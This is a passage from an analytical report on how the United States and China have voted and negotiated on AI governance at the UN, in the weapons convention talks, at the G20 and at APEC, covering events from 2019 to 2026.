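The United States also accepted the Assembly's call for a fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment for AI, which China can quote against American restrictions on its companies. Fu made this connection on the day of the adoption, when he criticised a proposed US Treasury rule on American investment in Chinese AI. But the resolution does not mention export controls or investment rules, so the United States could read the phrase as a general statement in favour of fair trade.

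Both texts could pass without a vote because they required little of either government. Neither created a new body or required any country to spend money, and both left out weapons. Each government also had its own resolution to protect. If Washington had called a vote on the Chinese text in July, it would have weakened the claim that the whole world supported the American one.

China then organised its supporters into an informal caucus of UN members. In December 2024, China and Zambia launched the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-building, which now makes joint statements at UN meetings.

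### The Global Digital Compact

On 22 September 2024 world leaders at the UN General Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future, a document on international cooperation, with the Global Digital Compact as an annex. The Assembly first voted to set aside a late Russian amendment, then adopted both texts without a vote. The United States and China both accepted them.

The Compact covers internet access, data and online safety as well as AI. Its AI chapter promises a scientific panel and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both of which later divided the United States and China. According to Minkara (2026) of the UN's Washington office, the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI proposed the panel after spending nearly a year looking for gaps in international discussions and concluding that those discussions lacked a shared factual basis. Governments also asked the Secretary-General to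 propose voluntary ways of paying for capacity building.

The United States has gradually retreated from the Compact. In March 2025 an American diplomat told the Assembly that the United States "rejects and denounces" the Sustainable Development Goals, which the Compact is meant to advance. The administration has moved away from the Compact most directly by opposing the two bodies promised in it.

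### Resolution 79/325

The Assembly created both bodies on 26 August 2025, after negotiations led by Spain and Costa Rica. The terms are modest:

| | Scientific panel | Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | 40 experts in a personal capacity, no more than two of any nationality | All UN members, with companies, researchers and civil society |
| Task | Assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts | Discuss cooperation and exchange experience |
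| Product | A report each year, and shorter briefs on particular subjects | A summary by the two co-chairs |
| Duration | Members' terms run from February 2026 to February 2029 | Geneva in July 2026 and New York in May 2027 |

The panel's reports must be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive", so the experts may tell governments what the evidence shows but not what to do about it. They have no power to inspect a company or demand its data. The Dialogue cannot adopt rules and meets for only two days a year. Neither body deals with military AI.

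Governments have one opportunity to negotiate a text. The co-chairs of the New York session are to consult them and try to reach "common understandings" on priorities for international AI governance. These would contribute to a review of the Compact in 2027.

Denmark, speaking for the EU, welcomed the consensus. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China (a bloc of developing countries that works closely with China), said the group had shown considerable flexibility but still wanted robust capacity building. The United Nations' summary of the meeting, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, includes both statements but records no American comment on the AI resolution.

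American diplomats let the AI resolution through, but at the same meeting that morning they called for a vote on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it. They were evidently paying attention and willing to stand alone. The administration does not seem to have explained why it did not oppose the AI resolution. It may have seen little harm in two bodies that had no members yet and had not met.

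### The vote of 12 February 2026

The Secretary-General, António Guterres, then proposed 40 people for the panel. When the list reached the Assembly on 12 February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote, and the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. China voted in favour, as did American allies in Europe and Asia. Another 72 members did not vote, so about three-fifths of the membership voted in favour. The Assembly had already established the panel the previous August, although some press reports described the February vote as establishing it.

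#### The American case

The American speaker, Lauren Lovelace, objected to the panel "as currently constituted" and called it and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She based the objection on sovereignty. She said the UN should concentrate on its core missions of peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that she said will decide economic and strategic competition in this century (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 2026).

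According to AP (2026), she also said that AI governance "is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate". She said the United States would not give up authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, because those governments wanted to impose "controlled surveillance societies". She complained that the UN had not chosen the panel transparently. The United States, she said, would instead work with "like-minded nations" to develop AI in line with shared values.

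#### The supporters' answer

Uruguay's representative, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, said that developing countries needed a fair part in shaping AI governance and regretted that anyone had called a vote on such an important matter. Spain's representative answered the point about sovereignty most directly, arguing that AI makes countries depend on one another and that this requires frameworks "that no State can build by itself".

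Other supporters focused on the panel's independence. Cyprus, speaking for the EU and 15 other countries (including Australia, Canada, South Korea and Israel), said the panel's legitimacy would depend on scientific excellence and independence. Britain wanted the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. China asked the panel to treat capacity building as a "core issue".

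Ukraine supported the panel but objected to one member, the Russian expert Andrei Neznamov. Its representative said Neznamov had close links with Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank, and that this raised concerns about a conflict of interest. The UN's summary gives no reason for Paraguay's vote or Tunisia's abstention.

#### How well the objections fit

The charge of overreach is weak against this panel because it can't regulate anything. The Assembly's duties under the UN Charter also include initiating studies that promote cooperation in economic, social and other fields, and a review of AI research is such a study. The United States itself brought AI to the Assembly in 2024. A stronger version of the argument is that scientific reports can make later regulation easier, as the UN climate panel's reports did for climate treaties. A government that opposes any global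 rules on AI therefore has a reason to object this early.

The complaint about the selection also has some merit. Guterres said that he had chosen from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by UNESCO, the UN's digital technology office and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecoms. But governments could only accept or reject the list as a whole, so Ukraine, which had doubts about one man, abstained on all 40. The Group of 77 had also asked for a transparent and merit-based process, in its *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), and it welcomed the result.

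The panel has two Chinese members and two American members (the computer scientist Vipin Kumar and the linguist Martha Palmer), so neither country has a majority. Authoritarian governments could still influence the panel, because a scientist from China or Russia may find it harder than an American to contradict their own government in public, even when serving in a personal capacity.

### The first Global Dialogue, Geneva, July 2026

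Eight days after the vote in New York, Kratsios told the New Delhi summit that too many forums, including the Global Dialogue, had a "general atmosphere of fear". The United States nevertheless sent a speaker to the Dialogue's first full session, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Guterres spoke of 193 nations taking part, but the United Nations later counted delegations from 163 countries.

China sent its minister of industry and information technology. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a briefing for the Brookings Institution, describes US participation as working-level. The US speaker was Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in Kratsios's office.

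#### What the United States said

Strickland did not mention the UN or the panel in her speech, according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, an automatic transcript of the second day. She said governments could speed up the adoption of AI by using it well themselves and by building public trust. She also mentioned the national framework that Kratsios had described in New Delhi, which the administration was working on with Congress.

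On security, Strickland argued that companies understand where AI is heading and governments do not. She said voluntary cooperation between them was therefore the only approach quick enough to deal with new problems without stifling innovation. President Trump had signed an order for such cooperation in June, allowing developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain advanced models before release. Strickland also hoped that sharing American AI abroad would lead to "bilateral diplomacy" and economic growth. The organisers switched off microphones after three minutes, and the transcript of her speech stops partway through an invitation to join the United States.

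#### What China said

The Chinese minister had spoken the day before. According to *Setting the Scene*, the United Nations transcript of the first day, he called the UN the primary channel for AI governance and made three proposals: equal rights for all countries to develop AI and benefit from it, cooperation on open-source models, and joint work on standards and norms based on broad consensus. He named the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen as examples of how open source had lowered costs. He acknowledged that AI brings unforeseen risks but proposed no specific limits on it.

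China's sharper points came from speakers other than its minister. China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, said digital sovereignty means countries can choose AI products without being coerced into taking sides, according to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026). Zambia, speaking for the Group of Friends, urged states not to apply unilateral economic measures that breach international law, and called for stable supply chains. This was the closest the plenary came to discussing the dispute over chips, and China's minister did not have to raise it.

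Many developing countries wanted what China was offering. In the consultations before the session, which drew over 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. But this did not make the participating governments Chinese allies. El Salvador co-chaired the Dialogue days after joining Pax Silica, the American supply-chain group. Kazakhstan also joined Pax Silica in June, spoke in Geneva, and then signed the agreement founding China's World AI Cooperation Organization in July.

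Some smaller states went further than either power. The prime minister of Eswatini said voluntary principles were not enough and asked for enforceable rules. Bahrain's minister said his country was leading exploratory work on a possible global AI treaty. Neither Strickland nor the Chinese minister took up the idea.

#### No agreed text

The two co-chairs of the Geneva dialogue, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, later published a summary of it, but governments did not negotiate a declaration there. The co-chairs saw "four areas of emerging convergence", according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. These include AI's promise for development, provided that countries build capacity rather than just gain access, and the persistent gaps in computing power, data and skills. The summary also covers human rights and the protection of children, according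 to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

The summary is the co-chairs' own account, closer to a read-out than a declaration, so it does not show that the United States or China accepted any of its points. This helped Washington, which could attend without having to endorse or refuse anything.

### The panel's first report

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) came out on 1 July, less than five months after the panel was appointed. The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist known for his warnings about advanced AI, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. According to the United Nations (2026), the panel warned that safeguards cannot keep up with the growth of AI's capabilities, and it plans a comprehensive report for 2027.

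The panel found that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, according to Tanner and colleagues' summary of the report. This supports developing countries' complaint that other countries control the technology, but China is one of those other countries. The panel also found that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete was doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling the agents lagged behind.

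The panel was cautious about jobs and did not conclude that AI will cause mass unemployment. It cited American evidence of falling employment among young workers in occupations exposed to AI, but also Danish evidence of almost no effect. The members who presented the work in Geneva pointed out that most of the research comes from rich, English-speaking countries, so there is the least evidence about the countries that most want the UN to act.

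Bengio and Ressa declined to make policy recommendations, arguing that these would politicise the evidence. Some of their colleagues came close to making them. One told the Dialogue that the world urgently needed coordinated international standards. Song Haitao, one of the two Chinese members, praised open-source AI and said that China's cooperation with the UN had helped developing countries. The Chinese minister made similar points later that morning. An American official looking for signs of government influence could quote Song's speech, but it was one of several presentations, and the finding that computing power is highly concentrated is based on figures that anyone can check.

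### What happens in 2027

The Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027, and its mandate then ends unless the Assembly renews it. The panel's members serve until 2029. Participants in a Brookings discussion in July thought the way forward was unclear, partly because the UN was about to change its Secretary-General, and they agreed that American engagement would improve any forum's chances of success.

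The planned consultations on "common understandings" will put more pressure on Washington than the Geneva meeting did. If governments try to agree on a text, the United States will have to help write it, block it or let it pass. If the Assembly votes on the Dialogue's future, the February result suggests the United States would lose.

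## United Nations votes on autonomous weapons, military AI and nuclear command

Between December 2023 and December 2025, the General Assembly adopted six resolutions on AI and weapons, all by recorded vote, unlike most of its texts on civil AI. Three are about autonomous weapons, two about military AI more generally, and one about AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons.

| Resolution | Subject | Adopted | Yes–no–abstain | United States | China |
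|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 | Autonomous weapons | 22 December 2023 | 152–4–11 | Yes | Abstained |
| 79/62 | Autonomous weapons | 2 December 2024 | 166–3–15 | Yes | Abstained |
| 79/239 | Military AI | 24 December 2024 | 159–2–5 | Yes | Yes |
| 80/57 | Autonomous weapons | 1 December 2025 | 164–6–7 | No | Abstained |
| 80/58 | Military AI | 1 December 2025 | 167–5–5 | No | Almost certainly yes |
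| 80/23 | AI in nuclear command | 1 December 2025 | 118–9–44 | No | Abstained |

The United States voted for all three texts under President Biden and against all three after President Trump returned to office. China has not voted against any of them.

The 2023 and 2024 votes come from the UN General Assembly's official roll calls, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) and *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024). For 2025, the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the states that opposed each text, and those that abstained on autonomous weapons and on military AI. China is not listed as opposing or abstaining on military AI, and it voted on other texts that morning, so it almost certainly voted yes. RSIS reports that China, India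 and Pakistan abstained on the nuclear text.

### What the resolutions ask for

The first resolution on autonomous weapons, in 2023, asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and write a report. The second, in 2024, provided for two days of consultations in New York. These took place in May 2025 with 96 states attending, and were the first mandated UN meeting on these weapons at its headquarters. According to Bruun and colleagues, many delegations welcomed the chance to discuss subjects that the talks in Geneva largely leave out, such as police use of autonomous weapons and their spread to armed groups.

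Austria and 30 co-sponsors asked for less in 2025. The Assembly called on members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to complete their draft elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". It encouraged states to hold further exchanges but did not arrange any. In *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called this approach modest and was disappointed that the sponsors had not asked for treaty negotiations to begin at once.

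The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored both resolutions on military AI. In 2024 the Assembly encouraged states to address the opportunities and challenges of military AI from humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical perspectives. It also asked the Secretary-General for a report, the first on the subject. In 2025 it repeated the encouragement and added three days of informal exchanges in Geneva, where states could discuss the report, "existing and emerging normative proposals" and next steps.

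Mexico proposed the resolution on nuclear command, control and communications systems, the networks that warn of an attack, carry information to leaders and transmit their orders to the forces. The Assembly demanded that humans keep control and oversight of these systems, including any that use AI, until nuclear weapons are eliminated. Although worded as a demand, this is a recommendation, like any other Assembly resolution. According to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025), it was the Assembly's first attempt to deal with the risks of AI in these systems. Klare notes that many experts fear false or corrupted data could "poison" such a system and lead to a hasty decision to launch.

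### Why the United States changed its vote

The United States opposed the military AI resolution, saying in its *Explanation of vote* to the First Committee that the Trump administration would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It said the resolution risked leading to a global regime with "centralized control over a critical technology" and over American forces. It also argued that letting the UN decide how AI develops would grossly violate national sovereignty and hold back innovation.

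The American delegation also argued that the United States did not need the UN's help. It called the country the "gold standard" for the use of AI, a phrase Vice President Vance had used in Paris, and said the Pentagon had been the first defence ministry to issue a policy on autonomy in weapons and to adopt ethical principles for military AI. It thanked the sponsors for consulting it and said it welcomed talks outside the UN with other nations.

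Little in the text explains the change. The United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* summarises the 2024 draft in almost the same terms that Klare uses for its successor. Neither resolution sets a rule for armed forces or creates a body to supervise them. The main addition was the three-day meeting, whose agenda included proposals for new norms. An American official could reasonably see a report followed by a meeting as the first steps towards a negotiation, although governments began informal meetings on autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2014 and still have no treaty.

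The American vote on autonomous weapons shows even more clearly that the policy changed, not the text. The United States voted under Biden for a resolution that created new consultations in New York, but under Trump it voted against one that created none and left the work in Geneva, where it has a veto. The sponsors had also kept a sentence recognising that new technologies could help protect civilians in some circumstances, an argument the United States has made for years.

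The administration opposed a three-day meeting on military AI but supports some other UN work on security and technology. In the same statement, the American delegation said it was pleased to join the consensus on a cybersecurity resolution, and recognised the importance of the UN's new permanent forum on that subject. It objected only to the forum's possible cost and to references to gender and the Sustainable Development Goals in an earlier report.

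AI was one of several subjects on which the American position hardened that autumn. *A New World Order Requires Bold Action* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025) records that the United States also called for votes on texts that the committee had recently adopted by consensus, including one on preventing an arms race in outer space. The United States was the only state to oppose the annual resolution on the treaty banning nuclear tests. Klare links the AI votes to Trump's aim of winning a "race" for dominance in the technology, and to technology companies' claims that international controls would hold them back.

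The US offer to talk outside the UN has led to little so far. Three months after making it, the United States declined in A Coruña to endorse the REAIM text, which was not connected to any UN vote.

### Why China abstains on autonomous weapons

In 2025, China explained its First Committee votes on autonomous weapons and nuclear command but not its vote on military AI, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). That suggests it had no serious reservations about the military AI text. The resolution suits China well because the forum is the UN, where China has wanted these discussions since at least 2023, and the wording is much less specific than that of the Seoul Blueprint, which China declined to endorse.

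China's three abstentions on autonomous weapons fit two positions it has taken for years in Geneva. One is that the weapons convention is the right place to discuss them. Russia makes the same argument more bluntly. In 2023 its delegate said Moscow would vote against the resolution because it was aimed at undermining the Geneva expert group, according to the UN General Assembly's verbatim record. China's position on the convention explains its 2024 abstention, when the resolution moved part of the discussion to New York, better than its 2025 abstention, when the Assembly told the Geneva group to finish its work.

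The other position is that a ban should cover only a narrow class of weapons. The 2025 resolution notes the Secretary-General's call for a binding instrument that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. China could hardly endorse that approach without agreeing to limits on many systems it considers acceptable. But voting against the text would have placed it among the few opponents, alongside Russia and the United States, and made its statements about human control look less sincere.

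Other governments with an active interest in these weapons have also withheld support. In 2024 Ukraine, Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states abstained, while the United States voted yes. In 2025 Poland was the only one of the six to abstain again. India opposed the 2023 resolution, abstained in 2024, and neither opposed nor abstained in 2025.

### AI in nuclear command and control

None of the nine states with nuclear weapons voted for resolution 80/23. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and China, India and Pakistan abstained. Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic also voted against it. The opposing votes and the 44 abstentions made it by far the least popular of the six texts.

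The United States had already accepted the principle of human control before the 2025 vote. In 2022 it joined Britain and France in promising to keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Seoul Blueprint, which all three endorsed, has similar wording. In 2025 they probably objected less to human control than to a text in which states without nuclear weapons demanded it of those that have them and tied the demand to nuclear disarmament. The three called for votes on several other nuclear resolutions that autumn, including those on the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons and on the treaty that bans them.

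China's abstention needs more explanation, because President Xi agreed with Biden in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The resolution goes further and covers the whole system, in which software might sort signals from radars and satellites long before anyone decides to fire. A government could leave the final order to humans and still want machines to do much of the earlier work. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* raises this concern in its preamble, which states that AI-driven decision-making could reduce human control and oversight.

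China also discloses very little about its nuclear command system. If it accepted a demand for oversight, other states might ask it to show how that oversight works. By abstaining, it avoided both that commitment and the embarrassment of voting against human control. The other abstaining states include allies of nuclear powers and states with different reasons, so the 44 abstentions do not represent a common position.

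The Assembly also voted separately on two of the resolution's paragraphs. Each received 104 votes in favor, 14 fewer than the resolution as a whole.

### The meetings and votes of 2026

States held the informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva in June 2026. They could not adopt rules there because the Assembly had arranged only an exchange of views, which the UN's disarmament office was to summarise for the autumn session. China's ambassador restated the country's position on human control. Harjani found that the talks produced no specific areas of agreement.

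In autumn 2026 the First Committee approved another resolution on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports that 163 states supported it. That is seven more than supported the committee's 2025 text, so American opposition has not reduced support for these resolutions. The increase had no effect on the more important review conference in Geneva a few weeks later, where a majority cannot decide anything by itself.

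### The talks under the weapons convention

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a framework treaty with five protocols, each on a type of weapon or a problem that weapons cause. The United States, China and Russia are among its 128 parties. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons want a sixth protocol.

#### How the veto works

By the convention's practice, the parties need consensus both to open negotiations on a protocol and to adopt the resulting text, so one objection can stop either step. A government can also keep a sentence it opposes out of the expert group's draft.

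Each protocol binds only the states that consent to it, so a state does not need the veto to keep its own weapons free of new rules. The veto lets it stop other states from using the convention to set a standard. Such a standard could affect a country that never joined, because its allies might refuse to join operations that use weapons they had renounced, and critics could judge its conduct by the text.

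Supporters of the convention accept this drawback because the talks include the states most likely to build the weapons. A treaty written without those states would be easier to agree on and might be stricter, but it would not restrict the largest armed forces.

#### The draft elements

From 2024 to 2026 the expert group had the task of drafting elements of a possible instrument, leaving open whether it would be binding. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, organised the draft under five headings:

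- a working description of the weapons
- how international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war, applies to them
- prohibitions and regulations
- other measures to make sure that states comply with the law
- accountability and responsibility

Support grew for two tiers of rules, under which states would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully and place limits and requirements on the others. States still disagreed about which weapons belong in each tier, and therefore about how much any ban would cover.

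States also disagreed over the word "lethal" in the description of the weapons. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping it, pointing out that it is in the group's title and mandate. Most states wanted to delete it because they feared a loophole for weapons that injure people or destroy property without killing anyone. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) suggested keeping the word but adding that a system is not excluded merely because it can be used without causing death. The United States gave this proposal initial support.

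India, Japan and Singapore wanted the description to cover only systems that by themselves identify possible targets, select one and attack it. They argued that if identification were left out, the group would end up discussing ordinary guided missiles. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and Britain thought that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that mentioning both would make the scope too narrow.

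The most important dispute is over human control. Most states accepted the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", which In den Bosch proposed. They also agreed that the control a lawful attack requires depends on the circumstances. A gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship at sea needs less supervision than a drone looking for soldiers in a town.

Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC argued that the law of war already requires human control and judgement, though this is not explicit in any treaty. The United States disagreed, regarding human control and judgement as useful guidance on how to comply with the law but not as legal requirements. A protocol on human control would mostly write down a duty that every state already has if Austria is right, but would create a new duty if the United States is right. The American view is consistent with the Pentagon's directive,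 which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" as a policy that the Pentagon can change.

In September 2026 the group agreed on a text. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (Geo News, 2026), an AFP report, described it as a definition agreed by nearly 130 countries and a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) called the group's report heavily watered down. Both descriptions may be right. Agreeing on any definition was progress after more than a decade without one, but the states least interested in a treaty had to accept every line of the text.

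#### China's definition of unacceptable weapons

China supports a ban in principle. In April 2018 it told the expert group that it wanted a protocol against the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, though it did not propose to ban their development. The same month it set out five features of the weapons it meant, and in 2022 it used them to define "unacceptable" autonomous weapons:

- *Lethality.* The weapon carries enough explosive or other means to kill.
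- *Autonomy.* No human intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out its task.
- *Impossibility of termination.* Once someone has started it, nobody can stop it.
- *Indiscriminate effect.* It kills and maims regardless of conditions, circumstances and targets.
- *Evolution.* It learns from its surroundings and extends its own abilities beyond what people expected.

China considers an autonomous weapon unacceptable only if it has all five features. A weapon is acceptable to China if it stays under human control, if people can suspend it at any time, and if it can follow the rules of war on distinguishing soldiers from civilians and avoiding excessive harm.

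Hardly any real weapon would meet China's definition. The law already forbids weapons that strike indiscriminately, and commanders have little use for one that cannot be recalled and changes its behaviour unpredictably. A drone might search an area for an hour, choose a vehicle by itself and destroy it. China's ban would not cover it if its operator could send a signal to cancel the mission, even if the operator never looked at the target. Most campaigners regard this kind of weapon as the main problem.

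The definition therefore lets China support a treaty without giving up anything its forces are likely to want. A more generous reading is that a narrow ban is easier to agree on, and that China's second category would still be regulated. The strictness of that regulation would depend on the meaning of "under human control", which China has not spelled out.

#### The American objection to a treaty

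The United States has opposed a binding treaty on autonomous weapons under presidents of both parties. It argues that the law of war already applies to every weapon and that states should focus on applying it well. It also argues that autonomy can spare civilians by making attacks more precise, and that a treaty written now could ban useful technology before anyone understands it.

The Biden administration was still willing to discuss the content of rules. In 2023 it joined Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, Poland and South Korea in submitting draft articles on autonomous weapons to the expert group. The articles would have prohibited weapons incapable of lawful use and required measures such as testing and training for other autonomous weapons. But they mostly restated existing law, and the seven governments did not propose to make them a treaty.

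According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), most governments at the review conference replied that existing law was not written with automated targeting in mind. A commander who attacks a building must judge whether the military advantage justifies the expected harm to civilians. It is unclear who makes that judgement when a machine chooses the building hours after its launch. The United States holds that the commander who launched it remains responsible. That may settle whom to blame, but it leaves open how much the commander must know beforehand.

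The United States and China have each taken a position that leaves them free to develop nearly all the autonomous weapons they may want, even though China says it wants a treaty and the United States does not. A ban on China's terms would cover almost no weapons, and voluntary norms on American terms would cover more but would not bind any country.

#### The review conference of November 2026

The parties hold a review conference every five years. The seventh was scheduled for 16 to 20 November 2026 but ended in the early hours of the 21st. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day.

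A clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the supporters. Jurist cites a Stop Killer Robots count of 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

Løvold, who reported from Geneva, describes how the central sentence changed as the sponsors tried to bring in Russia and the United States:

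| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | A protocol; then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol"; then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
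| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The expert group has two years, 2027 and 2028, to write this instrument. The parties will then decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, a decision that also requires consensus.

Accounts differ on who was responsible. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) mentions only Russia's opposition in its summary, while CNA's report of the same title (2026) also names the United States. Løvold describes both countries cutting back the text during the week, but only Russia rejecting the last versions. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised him to agree to any negotiations. The United States, which preferred voluntary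 norms, got an outcome it could accept without having to be the last to object.

Neither Løvold nor Jurist lists China among the states that blocked the mandate. China may have been willing to accept one, since it has supported a protocol on its own narrow terms since 2018, or it may have had no reason to speak up while Russia was objecting. Because one country's objection is enough to block consensus, the outcome does not show whether China would have agreed.

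The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that the parties had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate for binding rules. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate diluted, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called the result "an empty agreement".

Thöni has a point, because the group's earlier task was to collect elements of an instrument and it now has to write the instrument. The loss of the word "negotiate" may also matter less than it first seemed. In 2019, on a proposal by Russia, the General Assembly set up a committee "to elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and that committee produced a treaty. But the Assembly had decided in advance that the text would be a convention. In Geneva the sponsors gave up both an advance decision on the instrument's form and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions,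 which leaves the United States and Russia free to refuse a binding text in 2028.

#### Negotiating somewhere else

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it outside the convention. Groups of willing states did this after consensus talks failed to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, concluding separate treaties in 1997 and 2008. Supporters could also ask the General Assembly to start negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the treaty banning nuclear weapons.

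Until 2026 most states still preferred to negotiate in Geneva. Løvold thinks that those serious about protecting people will now have to negotiate elsewhere, and the votes in New York suggest that they could find a majority. But the United States, China and Russia have stayed out of both the mine and the cluster munition treaties, and they would probably stay out of a new treaty too.

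## APEC and the G20, where a text needs both countries

The G20 and APEC normally adopt their leaders' declarations by consensus, so neither the United States nor China can stay off a list of endorsers, as the United States did in Paris and China did in Seoul. Russia, Japan and several other countries also belong to both forums, so readers can't tell from a missing subject alone which country removed it.

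### The G20 AI Principles

G20 ministers for trade and the digital economy adopted the G20 AI Principles at Tsukuba, Japan, in June 2019, and the leaders welcomed them in Osaka later that month. The principles were among the first texts on AI that both the United States and China accepted. The G20 took the wording from a recommendation the OECD had adopted on 22 May. China is not an OECD member and had no part in that adoption, so the G20 gave it a way to support the same principles.

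There are five principles, addressed mainly to the people and organisations that build and run AI systems:

- *Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being.* AI should benefit people and the planet, including by reducing inequalities and protecting the environment.
- *Human-centred values and fairness.* AI should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values.
- *Transparency and explainability.* People should know when they are dealing with an AI system and be able to challenge its results.
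- *Robustness, security and safety.* Systems should work properly even under foreseeable misuse, and should not pose unreasonable safety risks.
- *Accountability.* Those who build and run the systems should answer for how they work.

The OECD had also made five recommendations to governments, on research, digital infrastructure, policy, skills and international cooperation. The G20 supported the principles, which set standards for AI developers, but only "took note" of the recommendations, a weaker form of approval.

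In 2019, both countries accepted language that they would later avoid or have trouble with. China accepted "democratic values", a phrase that also appears in the Seoul leaders' declaration it did not join. The first Trump administration accepted references to inclusion, sustainable development and gender inequality, and the second reportedly refused the Paris statement over similar wording. The OECD's May 2024 revision of its recommendation added, among other things, that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm, but the G20 text is still the 2019 version.

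### Later G20 declarations

G20 leaders have mostly reaffirmed the principles since then. Their longest passage on AI up to that point came in New Delhi in September 2023, two months before the Bletchley summit. They listed human rights, safety, regulation, human oversight, bias and privacy as matters to address, and supported a "pro-innovation" approach to governance that takes account of the risks. In Rio de Janeiro in November 2024 they recognised the UN's role in international cooperation on AI "alongside other existing fora", so China could cite the reference to the UN and the United States the reference to other forums.

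The United States boycotted the next summit, in Johannesburg on 22 and 23 November 2025. President Trump accused South Africa of persecuting its white minority, which the South African government denies. American officials also told South Africa that they opposed any summit document presented as a G20 consensus without US agreement. The leaders who attended still adopted a declaration on the first day, in which they welcomed an AI for Africa initiative, among other things. Because China took part and the United States did not, the declaration doesn't show what the two countries can agree on about AI.

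APEC handled a similar problem differently in 2018, when leaders meeting in Port Moresby could not agree on a declaration, largely because of a dispute between the United States and China over trade. Papua New Guinea's prime minister issued a chair's statement instead. Most economies accepted the full text, while a few had different or additional views on "a couple of sentences", according to APEC (2018). (APEC calls its members "economies" because they include Hong Kong and Taiwan.)

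### The APEC AI Initiative, November 2025

APEC leaders adopted their first joint text devoted to AI at their summit in Gyeongju, South Korea, held on 31 October and 1 November 2025. APEC (2025) published it as the *APEC Artificial Intelligence (AI) Initiative (2026-2030)*. Trump had left South Korea before the summit (Business Recorder, 2025), but his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, represented the United States. Xi Jinping attended and used his closing remarks to promote China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization, which the Initiative does not mention.

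The leaders set three objectives: economic growth through AI innovation, wider participation through cooperation and capacity building, and investment in resilient and energy-efficient infrastructure. They then agreed on 12 actions under three goals, in the text published by APEC:

| Goal | Actions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Successful AI transformation | 4 | Voluntary reviews of how ready each economy is for AI; exchange of policies and good practice |
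| AI capacities at all levels | 5 | Training for officials, businesses, workers and consumers; regional partnerships |
| Investment in AI infrastructure | 3 | Upgrading networks to meet demand for data; public-private partnerships |

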